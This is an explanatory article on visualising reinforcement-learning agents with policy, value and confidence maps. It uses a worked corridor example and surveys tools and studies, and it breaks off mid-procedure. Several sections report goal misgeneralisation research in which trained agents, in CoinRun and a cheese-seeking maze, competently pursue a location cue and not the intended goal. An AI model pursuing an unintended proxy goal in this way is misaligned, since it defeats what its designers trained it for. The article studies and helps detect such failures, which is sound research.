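# Visualising what reinforcement-learning agents value: policy, value and confidence maps

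## What are policy, value and confidence maps?

Policy maps, value maps and confidence maps are pictures of how an agent trained by reinforcement learning responds across many situations in its game. In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The finished agent is usually a neural network, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading its internal numbers one by one. But a researcher can place the agent anywhere in the game, including spots it would never reach by itself, and record the network's output. Doing this for every square of a maze, and marking each square with the result, produces a map.

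A policy map marks each position with the move the agent would make there. A value map marks it with the reward the agent expects to collect from there on, and a confidence map with how decided the agent is. ("Expects" and "decided" are shorthand for numbers that the network computes. Nothing about an inner life follows from them.)

The maps belong to the field of explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they aim to explain an agent's whole policy, one stretch of play, or a single action. The maps fit under visual analysis, one of the survey's four routes to explaining a whole policy.

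### A corridor of five cells

A small example can introduce nearly all the vocabulary. An agent stands in one of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. It can step left or right, but a step left from cell 1 hits a wall and leaves the agent in cell 1. Entering cell 5 earns 10 points and ends the game, and no other move earns points.

A *state* is one complete situation in the game. In the corridor, the state is just the cell the agent is in, so there are five states. In a maze game, a state includes the layout of the walls and the positions of the goal and the agent. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, distinguishes the state from an *observation*, which may leave out some of the situation. The difference matters a lot in a game seen through the agent's eyes, but hardly at all in a small maze drawn from above, because the screen shows the whole state.

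An *action* is a move the agent can make, and a *reward* is the number it receives after each move. A *policy* is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. The corridor agent follows a simple policy of stepping right with probability 1 in every state.

Rewards arrive at different times, and the *return* adds them up, with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor*, gamma (γ), for every step of delay:

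return = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next move, which counts in full. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that sets out these definitions, gives the general rule that a reward k steps ahead is worth γ^(k−1) times what it would be worth immediately. In the corridor gamma is 0.9, so each extra step of delay reduces a reward's remaining value by a tenth.

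The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its policy. In the corridor, the values are easiest to find by starting at the prize and working backwards.

- From cell 4 the next step pays 10, so cell 4 has a value of 10.
- From cell 3 the next step pays nothing and leads to cell 4. The value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.
- From cell 2 the next step leads to cell 3, which gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.
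- From cell 1 it leads to cell 2, which gives 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29.

The formula for the return gives the same answer directly. An agent in cell 1 gets its 10 points on the fourth step, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Cell 5 has value 0 because the agent can earn no more points once the game is over.

Each line of that calculation applies the *Bellman equation*, which underlies most reinforcement learning. It defines the value of a state as the reward expected on the next step plus gamma times the value of the next state. If the policy or the game involves chance, the equation averages over the possibilities.

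Values depend on the policy, which is easy to forget when looking at a value map. For example, a second agent might flip a fair coin before every step to choose left or right, in the same corridor with the same prize and gamma. Solving the Bellman equation then gives values of about 2.75, 3.36, 4.72 and 7.12 for cells 1 to 4. Even next to the prize, the value is well below 10 because the agent walks away half the time.

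Values also depend on gamma. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works through a similar corridor, five cells in a line with a reward of 1 at one end, for an agent that plays as well as possible. With gamma at 0, only the step straight into the goal has any value. With gamma at 1, the agent loses nothing by taking longer, so every starting cell has the same value and the values don't show which way to go. With gamma at 0.9, the values rise towards the goal. In the five-cell corridor with its prize of 10, the values would be 0, 0, 0, 10 with gamma at 0 and 10, 10, 10, 10 with gamma at 1. The slope in a value map therefore comes partly from a setting the designer chose, and colours shouldn't be compared directly between maps whose agents trained with different gammas.

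Two more quantities describe single actions. The *action value*, written Q, is the expected return if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the always-right agent in cell 3, stepping right has a Q of 9. Stepping left gives no reward and leads to cell 2, so its Q is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The *advantage* of an action is its Q minus the value of the state, or how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour there. Stepping left has an advantage of 7.29 − 9 = −1.71. The loss is fairly small because the agent takes only one wrong step before heading right again.

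Right is the best move available, but its advantage is exactly 0 because this agent always steps right, which makes that its average behaviour. Advantages always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. For the coin-flipping agent in the same cell, right has an advantage of about +1.69 and left about −1.69.

### Actor and critic

Anyone can work out the values in a corridor by hand, but a trained agent has to estimate them. Many agents have a separate part for this, called the *critic*, which takes in a state and outputs one number, its estimate of that state's value. The *actor* is the policy, which takes in the same state and outputs action probabilities. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes such a method as having "two learned components". Training adjusts the actor to improve the policy and the critic to predict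 the value of states under that policy.

The critic learns by regression, with training adjusting it to reduce the squared error between its prediction for a state and a target. The target is either the return the agent went on to collect or a mixture of real reward and the critic's own estimate for a later state. The actor learns from how the results of its actions compare with the critic's predictions. Training makes an action more probable if it led to more than the critic predicted, which gives it a positive estimated advantage, and less probable if it led to less.

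The actor and critic often share most of one network. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) used networks whose last layer had one output for each action and one for the value. One pass through such a network provides all the information needed to represent one state in all three maps.

Some agents have no separate actor. They learn Q for every action and take the action with the highest Q. These Q-values can supply both a policy map and a value map.

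The true value of a state depends on both the game and the policy. A value map of a trained agent shows the critic's estimate of that value, which may be poor, especially in states the agent rarely visited during training.

### The corridor as three maps

Here are the maps for the always-right agent, with the coin-flipping agent's maps below for comparison. The confidence rows use the simplest measure, the probability of the most likely move.

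| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right: policy map | → | → | → | → |
| Always right: value map | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Always right: confidence map | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin flip: policy map | ← or → | ← or → | ← or → | ← or → |
| Coin flip: value map | 2.75 | 3.36 | 4.72 | 7.12 |
| Coin flip: confidence map | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The *policy map* shows what the agent would do at each position. For the first agent, it is a row of identical arrows. A fuller version would print the probability of each move, because an arrow for the most likely move looks the same at 51% as at 99%.

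The *value map* shows how much future reward the agent expects from each cell. On a scale from pale (low) to dark (high), the first agent's corridor darkens steadily towards the right. Cell 5, the goal, is best left blank. Its value of 0 is correct, but showing it as the palest cell would mislead readers.

The *confidence map* shows how decided the agent is in each cell. For both agents the map is a single colour, representing 1 for the first agent and 0.5 for the second. The first agent is as decided in cell 1, four steps from the prize, as it is in cell 4, even though it assigns cell 1 a lower value. An agent can also be fully decided and wrong, as it would be if it always stepped left. There is more than one sensible measure of confidence, so a confidence map is hard to interpret unless its caption names the one used.

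*Finite Markov Decision Processes* contains a well-known value map of a slightly richer world, a grid of five squares by five. The agent moves at random in four directions, gamma is 0.9, and the agent loses 1 point when it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A earns 10 points and takes the agent to a square on the bottom edge. Any move from square B earns 5 points and takes it to a square nearer the middle. A has a value of 8.8, less than its immediate reward of 10, because the agent lands where it is likely to bump into the edge. B has a value of 5.3, more than its immediate reward of 5, because the agent lands on a square with a positive value. The agent never earns anything by leaving the centre square, but that square still has a value of 0.7. Its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75, and the Bellman equation multiplies that average by 0.9 to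 give 0.675, which rounds to 0.7.

It is a mistake to read a value map as a map of where the rewards are. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, puts "confusing reward with value" first in a list of practical pitfalls. Reading high value as preference goes a step further and is risky, because the critic's estimate also reflects distance, discounting and what the policy does next.

### Saliency maps and visitation heatmaps

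Two other kinds of picture look very much like these maps, and in a game drawn from above they can use the same floor plan and colour scale.

A *saliency map* shows which parts of a single observed image most affect the agent's output. Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps for agents playing Atari video games. They blurred a small patch of one frame, ran the network again and measured how much its output changed, then repeated this for patches all over the frame. They coloured patches blue if blurring them changed the actor's output and red if it changed the critic's. In the tennis-like game Pong, as the agent lined up its winning shot, the colour was on the agent's own paddle and barely on the ball. This shows which parts of that frame affected the network's output, but finding out what the agent would do with the ball somewhere else requires testing other states.

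Suppose the corridor game draws the agent as a dot in cell 2. A bright patch over cell 4 in a saliency map would mean that blurring that cell's pixels changes the output for an agent in cell 2, whereas in a value map it means that the critic's output is high for an agent in cell 4.

A *visitation heatmap* counts how often the agent has been in each place. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), a set of safety tasks built on the shooter game Doom, logs the agent's locations over the latest 1,000 games and overlays the counts on a plan of the level. Heatmaps from different stages of training show one agent first bumping into walls, then roaming widely and committing many safety violations. It next keeps its movements small to avoid violations, and finally settles on a policy that is both safe and well rewarded. These heatmaps are a useful record of behaviour, but they give no information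 about places the agent did not go.

In the corridor, if the always-right agent starts every game in cell 1, it passes through cells 1 to 4 once per game, so the heatmap is flat where the value map slopes. If it starts every game in cell 3, the heatmap is empty at cells 1 and 2, but the policy map still has arrows there, because a researcher can put the agent in those cells and see which action it chooses. A high count also doesn't necessarily mean a high value, since the agent may have been stuck in that cell.

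A map's appearance isn't enough to identify its kind. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) colours the squares of a maze for an agent that sometimes ignores its cheese and heads for the top-right corner. The result looks like a visitation heatmap, but each colour shows the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to the moves along the path from the start to that square, not a count of visits.

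### What a score leaves out

Using these maps takes more work than reading the agent's score, but agents with different goals can get the same score. In the corridor, an agent that heads for the prize and an agent that just keeps going right both collect 10 points every time.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one the training reward was meant to teach. It differs from ordinary failure, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings dies, gets stuck or flails about. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the platform game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of this result.

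During training, the score would not have shown whether the agent was seeking the coin or the end of the level, because reaching one meant reaching the other. Even a score from the altered levels can be hard to interpret. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The difference could plausibly come from better dodging of monsters and lava rather than from seeking the coin.

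A map drawn only in the original setting can be as uninformative as the score. In the corridor, the prize-seeker and the right-goer have identical policy maps, with four arrows pointing right. If the prize is moved to cell 1 and the game starts from any other cell, the prize-seeker's arrows reverse while the right-goer's do not change.

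## How is a map drawn from a trained network?

To draw a map, a researcher needs the trained network and a version of the game whose state a program can overwrite. The procedure is short:

1. Fix one level, with its walls and goal in place.
2. Put the agent on a free square.
3. Render the observation the agent would receive there.
4. Run the network once on that observation.
5. Record the action probabilities and the critic's value.
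6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other free square, then colour each square according to its result.

The agent takes no steps and the network does not learn while the map is being drawn. The maze study by Mini and colleagues uses a 25-by-25 game grid, so one map takes at most 625 runs of the network.

That study used *procgen-tools*, which the shard theory team wrote during a research fellowship. One command builds a maze from a seed number, which fixes the layout. Another unpacks the game's saved state into named variables. A researcher can then change a variable, write the state back into the game and render a new image. The documentation's example moves the cheese to position (6, 7). A single function does all the placing and querying, and it needs only the maze and the policy.

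The maze network has 15 outputs but only five distinct effects: three outputs move the agent left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down and seven leave it where it is. The program has to add up the probabilities of outputs with the same effect before it draws the map. Otherwise, a move whose probability is split among three outputs could appear less likely than a move with only one output, even when it is more likely.

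The shard theory team usually prefers such a picture to watching sampled games, because it removes the randomness and shows the whole maze in one frame. If the network gives a probability of 0.7 to one branch of a fork, a viewer would need to watch the agent reach that fork about 80 times to estimate the probability to within 0.1. The map shows the probability after one run of the network, and does the same for forks that the agent seldom reaches.

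### When the state is more than a position

In the maze, the network's response depends on the layout, the position of the cheese and the position of the agent. In an ordinary map, the layout and the cheese stay fixed while the agent moves. Mini and colleagues also drew maps in which the cheese moved instead. They coloured each square by how readily the agent would go there from the start if the cheese were on it. Both kinds of map use the same floor plan, so readers need a caption to know whether the agent or the cheese moved.

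Most games have more variables than a flat picture can show, so a map shows only a slice through them. In Racetrack, a standard test problem, a car drives on a grid, and its state is its position plus its velocity. On each turn it can accelerate by one unit in any of eight directions or keep its velocity. The right action for a stationary car may make a fast one on the same square crash, so the track needs a separate policy map for each velocity.

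The tool that Groß, Klauck and colleagues describe in *Glyph-Based Visual Analysis of Q-Learning Based Action Policy Ensembles on Racetrack* lets the user choose which velocities to show. If the user selects one velocity, the tool draws one symbol on each square. If the user selects several, it draws a cluster of small symbols, arranged by velocity. On a track with 606 free squares, the tool evaluated 121 velocities per square for ten different networks, about 733,000 queries, in only 3.2 seconds. Keeping the inputs consistent is harder, because these networks also take in the car's distance from the track's edge in eight directions and three measurements of its distance from the goal, which the tool has to recalculate for every placement of the car.

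Memory makes a map harder to draw. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the policy of such an agent depends on both the observation and the hidden state. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) demonstrates this. Whenever the agent reached the goal of a random maze, the program returned it to the start without resetting its memory. Although the agent started from the same square of the same maze each time, its path became shorter over successive attempts because of what it carried over in memory.

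A researcher who places a recurrent agent on a square has to give it a memory too. Blank memory is the easiest choice, but the map may then show how the agent responds when it doesn't know where it is. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016) trained a separate decoder to read a maze agent's position from its internal activity. The decoder's uncertainty jumped whenever the game moved the agent to a new place, then fell as the agent worked out its location. If the researcher instead copies one memory from a real game onto every square, the agent remembers one place while seeing another. The researcher can also walk the agent to each square and query it on arrival. The memory is then genuine, but the map depends on the route, and the researcher has to force the agent's moves to get it to squares it avoids.

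Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing a simpler network. *Understanding RL Vision* uses an agent without recurrent memory to avoid having to visualise several frames at once. But many Atari agents without recurrence still take the last four frames as input. When a researcher places such an agent on a square, there are no earlier frames, so the researcher must invent them.

When a game has moving enemies, the researcher must again choose what to hold fixed. In the Atari game Amidar, the player fills in the lines of a grid while five enemies patrol it. For *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Witty, Lee and colleagues built a version that lets a researcher put the player and the enemies anywhere. The enemies normally follow a fixed schedule, so choosing a moment sets all five of their positions, and a map can show every player position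 at that moment. A map for a few steps later may be different because the enemies have moved.

### Games too large to enumerate

Freezing the enemies works less well when they move at random. In *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), Gros, Groß and colleagues added traffic to Racetrack, which made the number of states grow exponentially with the number of cars. They therefore mapped only the states from recorded drives. Their tool groups dangerous moments by the agent's position and draws rings showing how many steps remained before a collision if nobody changed speed. They leave open how to filter the huge number of traffic situations possible in one place.

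They tested the tool on 68 students, half of whom had a plainer display of the same drives. The two groups did not differ statistically significantly when classifying situations shown to them, but students with the full tool gave clearly more correct answers when they had to find examples of each type themselves.

A map that plots only visited states contains only states the game really produced, but like a visitation heatmap, it is blank wherever the agent did not go. The smallest version is a running plot, such as the blog EFAVDB's demonstration, which shows an agent's value estimate and action probabilities live as it moves around a grid looking for gifts. The value estimate tends to spike when the agent stands in front of an unopened gift.

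If positions are continuous, a researcher can query the network at regularly spaced points. *Policy Representation via Diffusion Probability Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws arrows at 49 points on a plane and plots values at 10,000. For an agent trained with the algorithm PPO, the plotted value is that of the state, while for the other agents it is the Q-value of the action the agent would take.

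Many games have no useful floor plan. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the paddle's position is a small part of the state. Early work on Atari agents arranged states by the network's internal activity instead. *Visualizing Dynamics* (2016) collected 120,000 states from each of two games and recorded the 512 numbers in the network's last hidden layer for each state. A program compressed these to 50 numbers, then used a method called t-SNE to place each state as a dot on a plane, with similar states close together. *Graying the black box* (2016) also used t-SNE, which reduces the tendency of dots to crowd into the centre. The resulting layout is called an *embedding*, and colouring each dot by the network's value estimate turns it into a value map.

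An embedding can show similarities that are not visible on the screen. *Learning low-dimensional state embeddings and metastable clusters from time series data* (2019) embedded states from the shooting game Demon Attack with a method that places states close together if they lead to similar near futures. Some neighbouring dots came from screens that looked quite different but had similar values.

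The drawback is that the axes don't correspond to anything in the game, so a dot's location doesn't represent a place or a direction. Each layout is also specific to one network. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that it is unclear how to compare separately trained agents this way. Its software makes a first attempt by arranging states according to the contents of the console's memory, which has the same format for every agent. The 2026 survey by Saulières still includes analysis of these internal spaces as a branch of visual analysis.

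Interactive tools deal with large numbers of states by letting the user look at a few at a time. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) introduced PolicyExplainer, which works on any game whose states consist of features a person can read, such as a taxi's row and column. One panel shows each state as a dot, placed near states with similar features and coloured by the agent's chosen action. Another ranks states by how much the choice of action matters, measured as the highest Q-value minus the average over all actions. In cell 3 of the corridor, where the Q-values are 9 for right and 7.29 for left, this is 9 − 8.145 = 0.855. For selected states, a row of coloured swatches shows the Q-value of every action.

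Users can also click to ask why the agent takes an action, why it doesn't take another, or when it takes a given action. The answers come from a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the features, which the program fits to the agent's choices across the whole state space.

- For "why", the tool shows the tests that lead to the action in that state.
- For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent does take the other action, and shows the tests for both.
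- For "when", it shows the three branches that cover the most states in which the agent takes the action.

In one example, a robot can carry two boxes but walks past the second while carrying only one. The network's outputs show that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing.

The trees matched the agents' choices at least 99% of the time, so they describe behaviour well. They explain it less well, because a tree with different tests might fit the same choices, and the network may compute those choices in another way. In evaluations that included ten graduate students, Mishra and colleagues found that the tool promoted trust and understanding better than written explanations did. The method needs readable features, so it can't be used on agents that work from pixels, including the maze agent.

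### Colour scales and averages

Plotting software often fits the colour scale to each picture, giving its lowest value the palest colour and its highest the darkest. The table shows this effect for the two corridor agents. Shades run from 0 (palest) to 1 (darkest), and the shared scale covers values from 0 to 10.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, own scale | 0 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 1 |
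| Coin flip, own scale | 0 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Always right, shared scale | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Coin flip, shared scale | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The two maps look much alike when each has its own scale, even though the palest shade in the first map marks a value of 7.29 and the darkest in the second marks 7.12. Only the shared scale shows that the first agent's values are higher everywhere. Maps of one agent at different stages of training need a shared scale for the same reason.

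A fixed colour scale can also hide errors. In the Racetrack study by Groß and colleagues, rewards and correct Q-values had to lie between −100 and 100, but the networks' estimates went below −1,500. By default, the tool clips values at ±100, which keeps ordinary differences visible but gives an impossible −1,500 the same colour as a correct −100. The alternative setting stretches the scale to fit the most extreme estimate, so states worth 0 and 100 differ by about 3% of the scale and most of the track looks uniform.

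Averaging over levels also loses information. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) plots value against position in several maps of one game and finds that the plot changes significantly from map to map because the walls and the goal move. Suppose a prize-seeking agent in the corridor plays one level with the prize in cell 5 and another with it in cell 1. Its values in cells 2, 3 and 4 are 8.1, 9 and 10 in the first level and 10, 9 and 8.1 in the second. The averages are 9.05, 9 and 9.05, which are nearly flat even though the values slope steeply in each level. Averaging the action probabilities gives 0.5 for each direction, the same policy map as that of the agent that flips a coin.

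### Squares the agent would never reach

The placing procedure treats all free squares alike, but the network may have trained heavily on some and not at all on others. Witty and colleagues divide states into three groups. *On-policy* states are those the agent meets when it follows its own policy from the start. *Off-policy* states are those it could reach by playing differently. *Unreachable* states are legal but can't be reached by any way of playing. The maze agent's training always put the cheese in the top-right region, so every state with the cheese elsewhere is unreachable in the training game.

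Their Amidar agent performed badly outside its usual states. If it started on a random square, or with a few lines already filled in, it mostly stood still and often finished the game without filling a single line. It also overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors in normal play were small and evenly spread around zero. A value map of such an agent would tend to be too dark in the places it never goes, and a reader could easily conclude that the agent is drawn to them.

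Those results are from 2018 and cover a single game. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explained how an agent can come to ignore information it needs. One of their games has two rows of squares, and the best route stays in the top row. The agent observes which row it is in, but once it has settled on that route the row never changes, so the network can stop using that information. A map drawn from such a network would have the same arrows in both rows, and those in the bottom row could be wrong.

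An agent can also fail on a familiar square. In another of the researchers' games, a green or purple signal at the start indicates which of two goals gives a reward. A trained agent takes a different route for each colour, so it can forget the signal and go by its location. When the researchers added ice that pushed agents from one route to the other, the agents could no longer pick the correct goal. They knew the squares well, but during training they had stopped reaching them after seeing that colour.

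Agents trained with PPO, which learns only from games played by the current policy, performed worse away from their usual routes as they settled into those routes. Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored older games, did not get worse if the store was large. In the signal game, replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones during training prevented the decline, but in a game about fetching a key, random noise was not enough. *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists several other studies with evidence of the same problem. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training an agent on more of the states it can reach makes it less likely to rely on chance correlations, which should help even in states it can't reach.

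An arrow on an unvisited square still accurately records what the network would do if the agent were there, though the value estimate may be poor. A visitation heatmap of the agent's training games, drawn on the same floor plan, helps show where poor estimates are likely, and the mapmaker can fade or hatch those squares.

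## What does a policy map show about where an agent is heading?

Each mark on a policy map describes one move from one square, so a reader has to join up many marks to see where the agent is heading. A *vector field* helps by putting an arrow on every square for the reader to follow. A path-probability heatmap combines the moves by calculation, colouring each square by how readily the agent would walk there from its starting point. Mini and colleagues drew both for a maze agent in 2023, then examined the network's internals to test what the pictures suggested.

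### One arrow per square

The arrow on a square adds up the agent's possible moves. Each move counts as a step in its own direction, with a length equal to its probability, so the arrow's two coordinates are:

x = P(right) − P(left)

y = P(up) − P(down)

Turner, who supervised the maze study, gives the example of a square where the network assigns probability 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to staying put. The arrow's coordinates are 0.6 (right minus left) and −0.04 (up minus down), so it points almost exactly right and is about 0.6 long. An arrow reaches length 1 only if the agent is certain to move in one direction.

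Very different policies can produce the same arrow. In each row of this table, the arrow has length zero:

| Left | Right | Up | Down | Stay put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first agent moves sideways four times in five, the second is equally likely to move in any of the four directions, and the third never moves. Each square has five probabilities that add up to 1, so four of them can vary freely. An arrow has only an angle and a length, so, as Mini and colleagues point out, it loses two numbers on every square.

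Longer arrows can mislead too. An arrow of length 0.3 pointing right could come from an agent that steps right with probability 0.3 and otherwise waits, or from one that steps right with probability 0.65 and left with probability 0.35. The first never turns back, while the second moves back and forth. An agent that moves up or right with equal probability gets a diagonal arrow, although it can't move diagonally.

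The cancelling of opposite directions matters most at forks. If the cheese lies to the left of a junction and the corner to the right, and the agent gives each branch 50%, the map shows no visible arrow on the square where the agent's choice matters most. The shard theory team's software can also draw a separate arrow for each direction, which avoids this problem but makes the map busier. The team found the single arrows good enough for judging the agent's behaviour by eye.

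A reader can see where the agent tends to end up by starting on any square and following the arrows until they converge or stop. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, discussed below under checking, makes this method exact by following only the most likely move from each square.

 
That 2026 paper uses the result to sort squares into those that lead to the goal and those that lead to a trap elsewhere.

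### The probability of a path

The mazes in the study have no loops, so only one direct route leads from the start to any given square. Multiplying the probabilities of the moves along that route gives the chance that the agent gets there without a pause or a wrong turn. But the product shrinks with every step. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 has a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row and a 0.5% chance of doing so fifty times. A map of these products would be pale almost everywhere except near the start.

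*Normalised path probability* corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities:

normalised path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

Here t is the number of moves along the direct route, and p₁ to pₜ are their probabilities. For a square three moves away, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the product is 0.405 and its cube root is 0.74. If every move had a probability of 0.9, the result would be 0.9 for a route of any length.

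Two agents can both score 0.74 and have different chances of arriving, so the score doesn't mean a 74% chance of arriving. The chance depends on what the agent does when it doesn't take the direct step. If it stays where it is and tries again, it is certain to arrive given enough time. If it goes down another branch and never comes back, its chance is 40.5%.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the agent often takes the route, either. Suppose a route has twenty steps, nineteen with a probability of 0.9 and one turning that the agent takes only once in a hundred times. The normalised path probability is still 0.72, because the nineteen likely steps outweigh the unlikely turning. A heatmap can therefore make it look as if the agent takes side passages off its favourite route much more often than it does.

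### The maze agent

Langosco and colleagues built the agent to test an idea from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. They used the maze game from Procgen, a set of games that generate a new level each time. In the original maze game, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese placed at random. They trained the agent with the cheese always in the top-right corner, then moved the cheese. The agent ignored it and went to the corner.

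In training, the cheese was always in the corner, so that agent had no reason to tell the two apart. The researchers therefore also trained networks with the cheese at a random spot within a larger region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the agents did when the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers were somewhat surprised, though, that the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) has since rebuilt the maze to study how to prevent this, with a setting for how often the cheese appears at random instead of in the corner.

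Langosco and colleagues said that objectives other than the ones they named might explain their agents' behaviour, and that showing one plausible candidate was enough for their purposes. Their results in a second version of the maze show why this caution is needed. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek later trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. They concluded that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

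Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks on the cheese maze, and Mini and colleagues chose the one trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5-by-5 region. It has 3.5 million parameters and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes, earning 10 points whenever it reached the cheese. The agent always starts in the bottom-left corner. By the end of training it reached the cheese in nearly every training maze, so too little practice can't explain what it does in other mazes.

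The vector fields suggested that the agent generally goes to the cheese when it is nearby and otherwise heads up and to the right. In one maze, though, the agent turns away towards the top-right corner when it is only three squares north of the cheese. In another, the arrows converge on a dead end well below the corner. Mini and colleagues had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first they dismissed mazes like the second as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and said that the agent's goals were richer than those two. They also warned that they had chosen the published mazes because they were interesting, so the selection gives a skewed picture of the agent, which does reach the cheese in many new mazes.

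The path-probability heatmap gives a similar impression. Its strongest colours lie on and near the route from the bottom-left corner to the top-right, where the cheese used to be.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) used a network from the same family and hand-drawn mazes to investigate what draws the agent that way. With no cheese in the maze, the network gave moving up a probability of over 80%. To test whether this was just a habit of moving up, they built a maze in which the agent could go up or step left, closer to its target. It went left with a probability of 96%.

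They also considered whether the corner might be a stop on the way to the cheese. If so, an agent already in the corner should head for the cheese. When they put it there, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. Each of these tests used a single maze, so they rule out simple explanations for those mazes but don't show how common the behaviour is.

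### Predicting the choice at a fork

To find out how common it is, Mini and colleagues needed many mazes in which the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Often it doesn't have to, because the cheese is on the way to the corner. They ran the agent once on each of 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had the cheese outside the training region and a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split.

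The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, although the selected vector fields might easily give the impression that it usually doesn't. This rate is also the baseline for prediction, because always guessing "cheese" would be right equally often.

The researchers then tried to predict the outcome from the maze alone. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. Of eleven features they tried one at a time, six beat the baseline. Many of these were so closely correlated that their weights were unreliable, and some weights switched between positive and negative when the researchers changed the sample. Three features had weights that kept the same sign throughout, and together they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy.

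| Feature | Weight | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three weights are negative, so greater distances make the agent less likely to reach the cheese. Mini and colleagues advise against reading much into their sizes. The accuracies are more informative. The distance from the cheese to the corner contributes most, and dropping either of the other two distances makes little difference to accuracy, partly because they overlap.

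Raising accuracy from 71.4% to 82.4% removes just under 40% of the errors. Perfect prediction is impossible because the agent picks its moves at random according to its probabilities. If it takes one branch of a fork 70% of the time, nobody can predict which branch it will take on a given run with more than 70% accuracy.

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is the most surprising of the three features. The agent has to walk around walls, so an agent that only maximised discounted reward would count steps and ignore how close the cheese looks. Mini and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that seeing the cheese nearby makes the agent more likely to pursue it. The evidence is weaker than for the other two features. In a second batch of 10,000 mazes, this distance did not improve some of the predictions. The researchers also repeated the analysis on thirteen networks,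 including the original, with training regions of different sizes. The weights for the other two features were negative in all thirteen, but the weight for this one was zero in three networks and slightly positive in another.

Mini and colleagues posted an earlier version of the analysis in March 2023 that included a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region. Its weight had the opposite sign from what they expected. A reader warned that correlated features can produce misleading signs, and after further checks the researchers concluded that the sign was a statistical artefact.

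A vector field can help test whether a distance causes the agent's choice, which correlations like these can't show. The researchers edited a maze so that the walk from the decision square to the cheese became longer while the straight-line distances stayed the same. The arrows then showed that the agent was far less likely to go for the cheese.

### Testing the reading inside the network

If the agent steers by the position of the cheese, then something inside the network should represent that position, and changing that representation should change the route. The network has 128 *channels* about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers called activations. Each grid roughly follows the layout of the screen. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven channels with high numbers where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high numbers moved too.

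To test whether the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, they swapped in numbers from a different maze:

1. Run the network on the first maze and note its likeliest move at the decision square.
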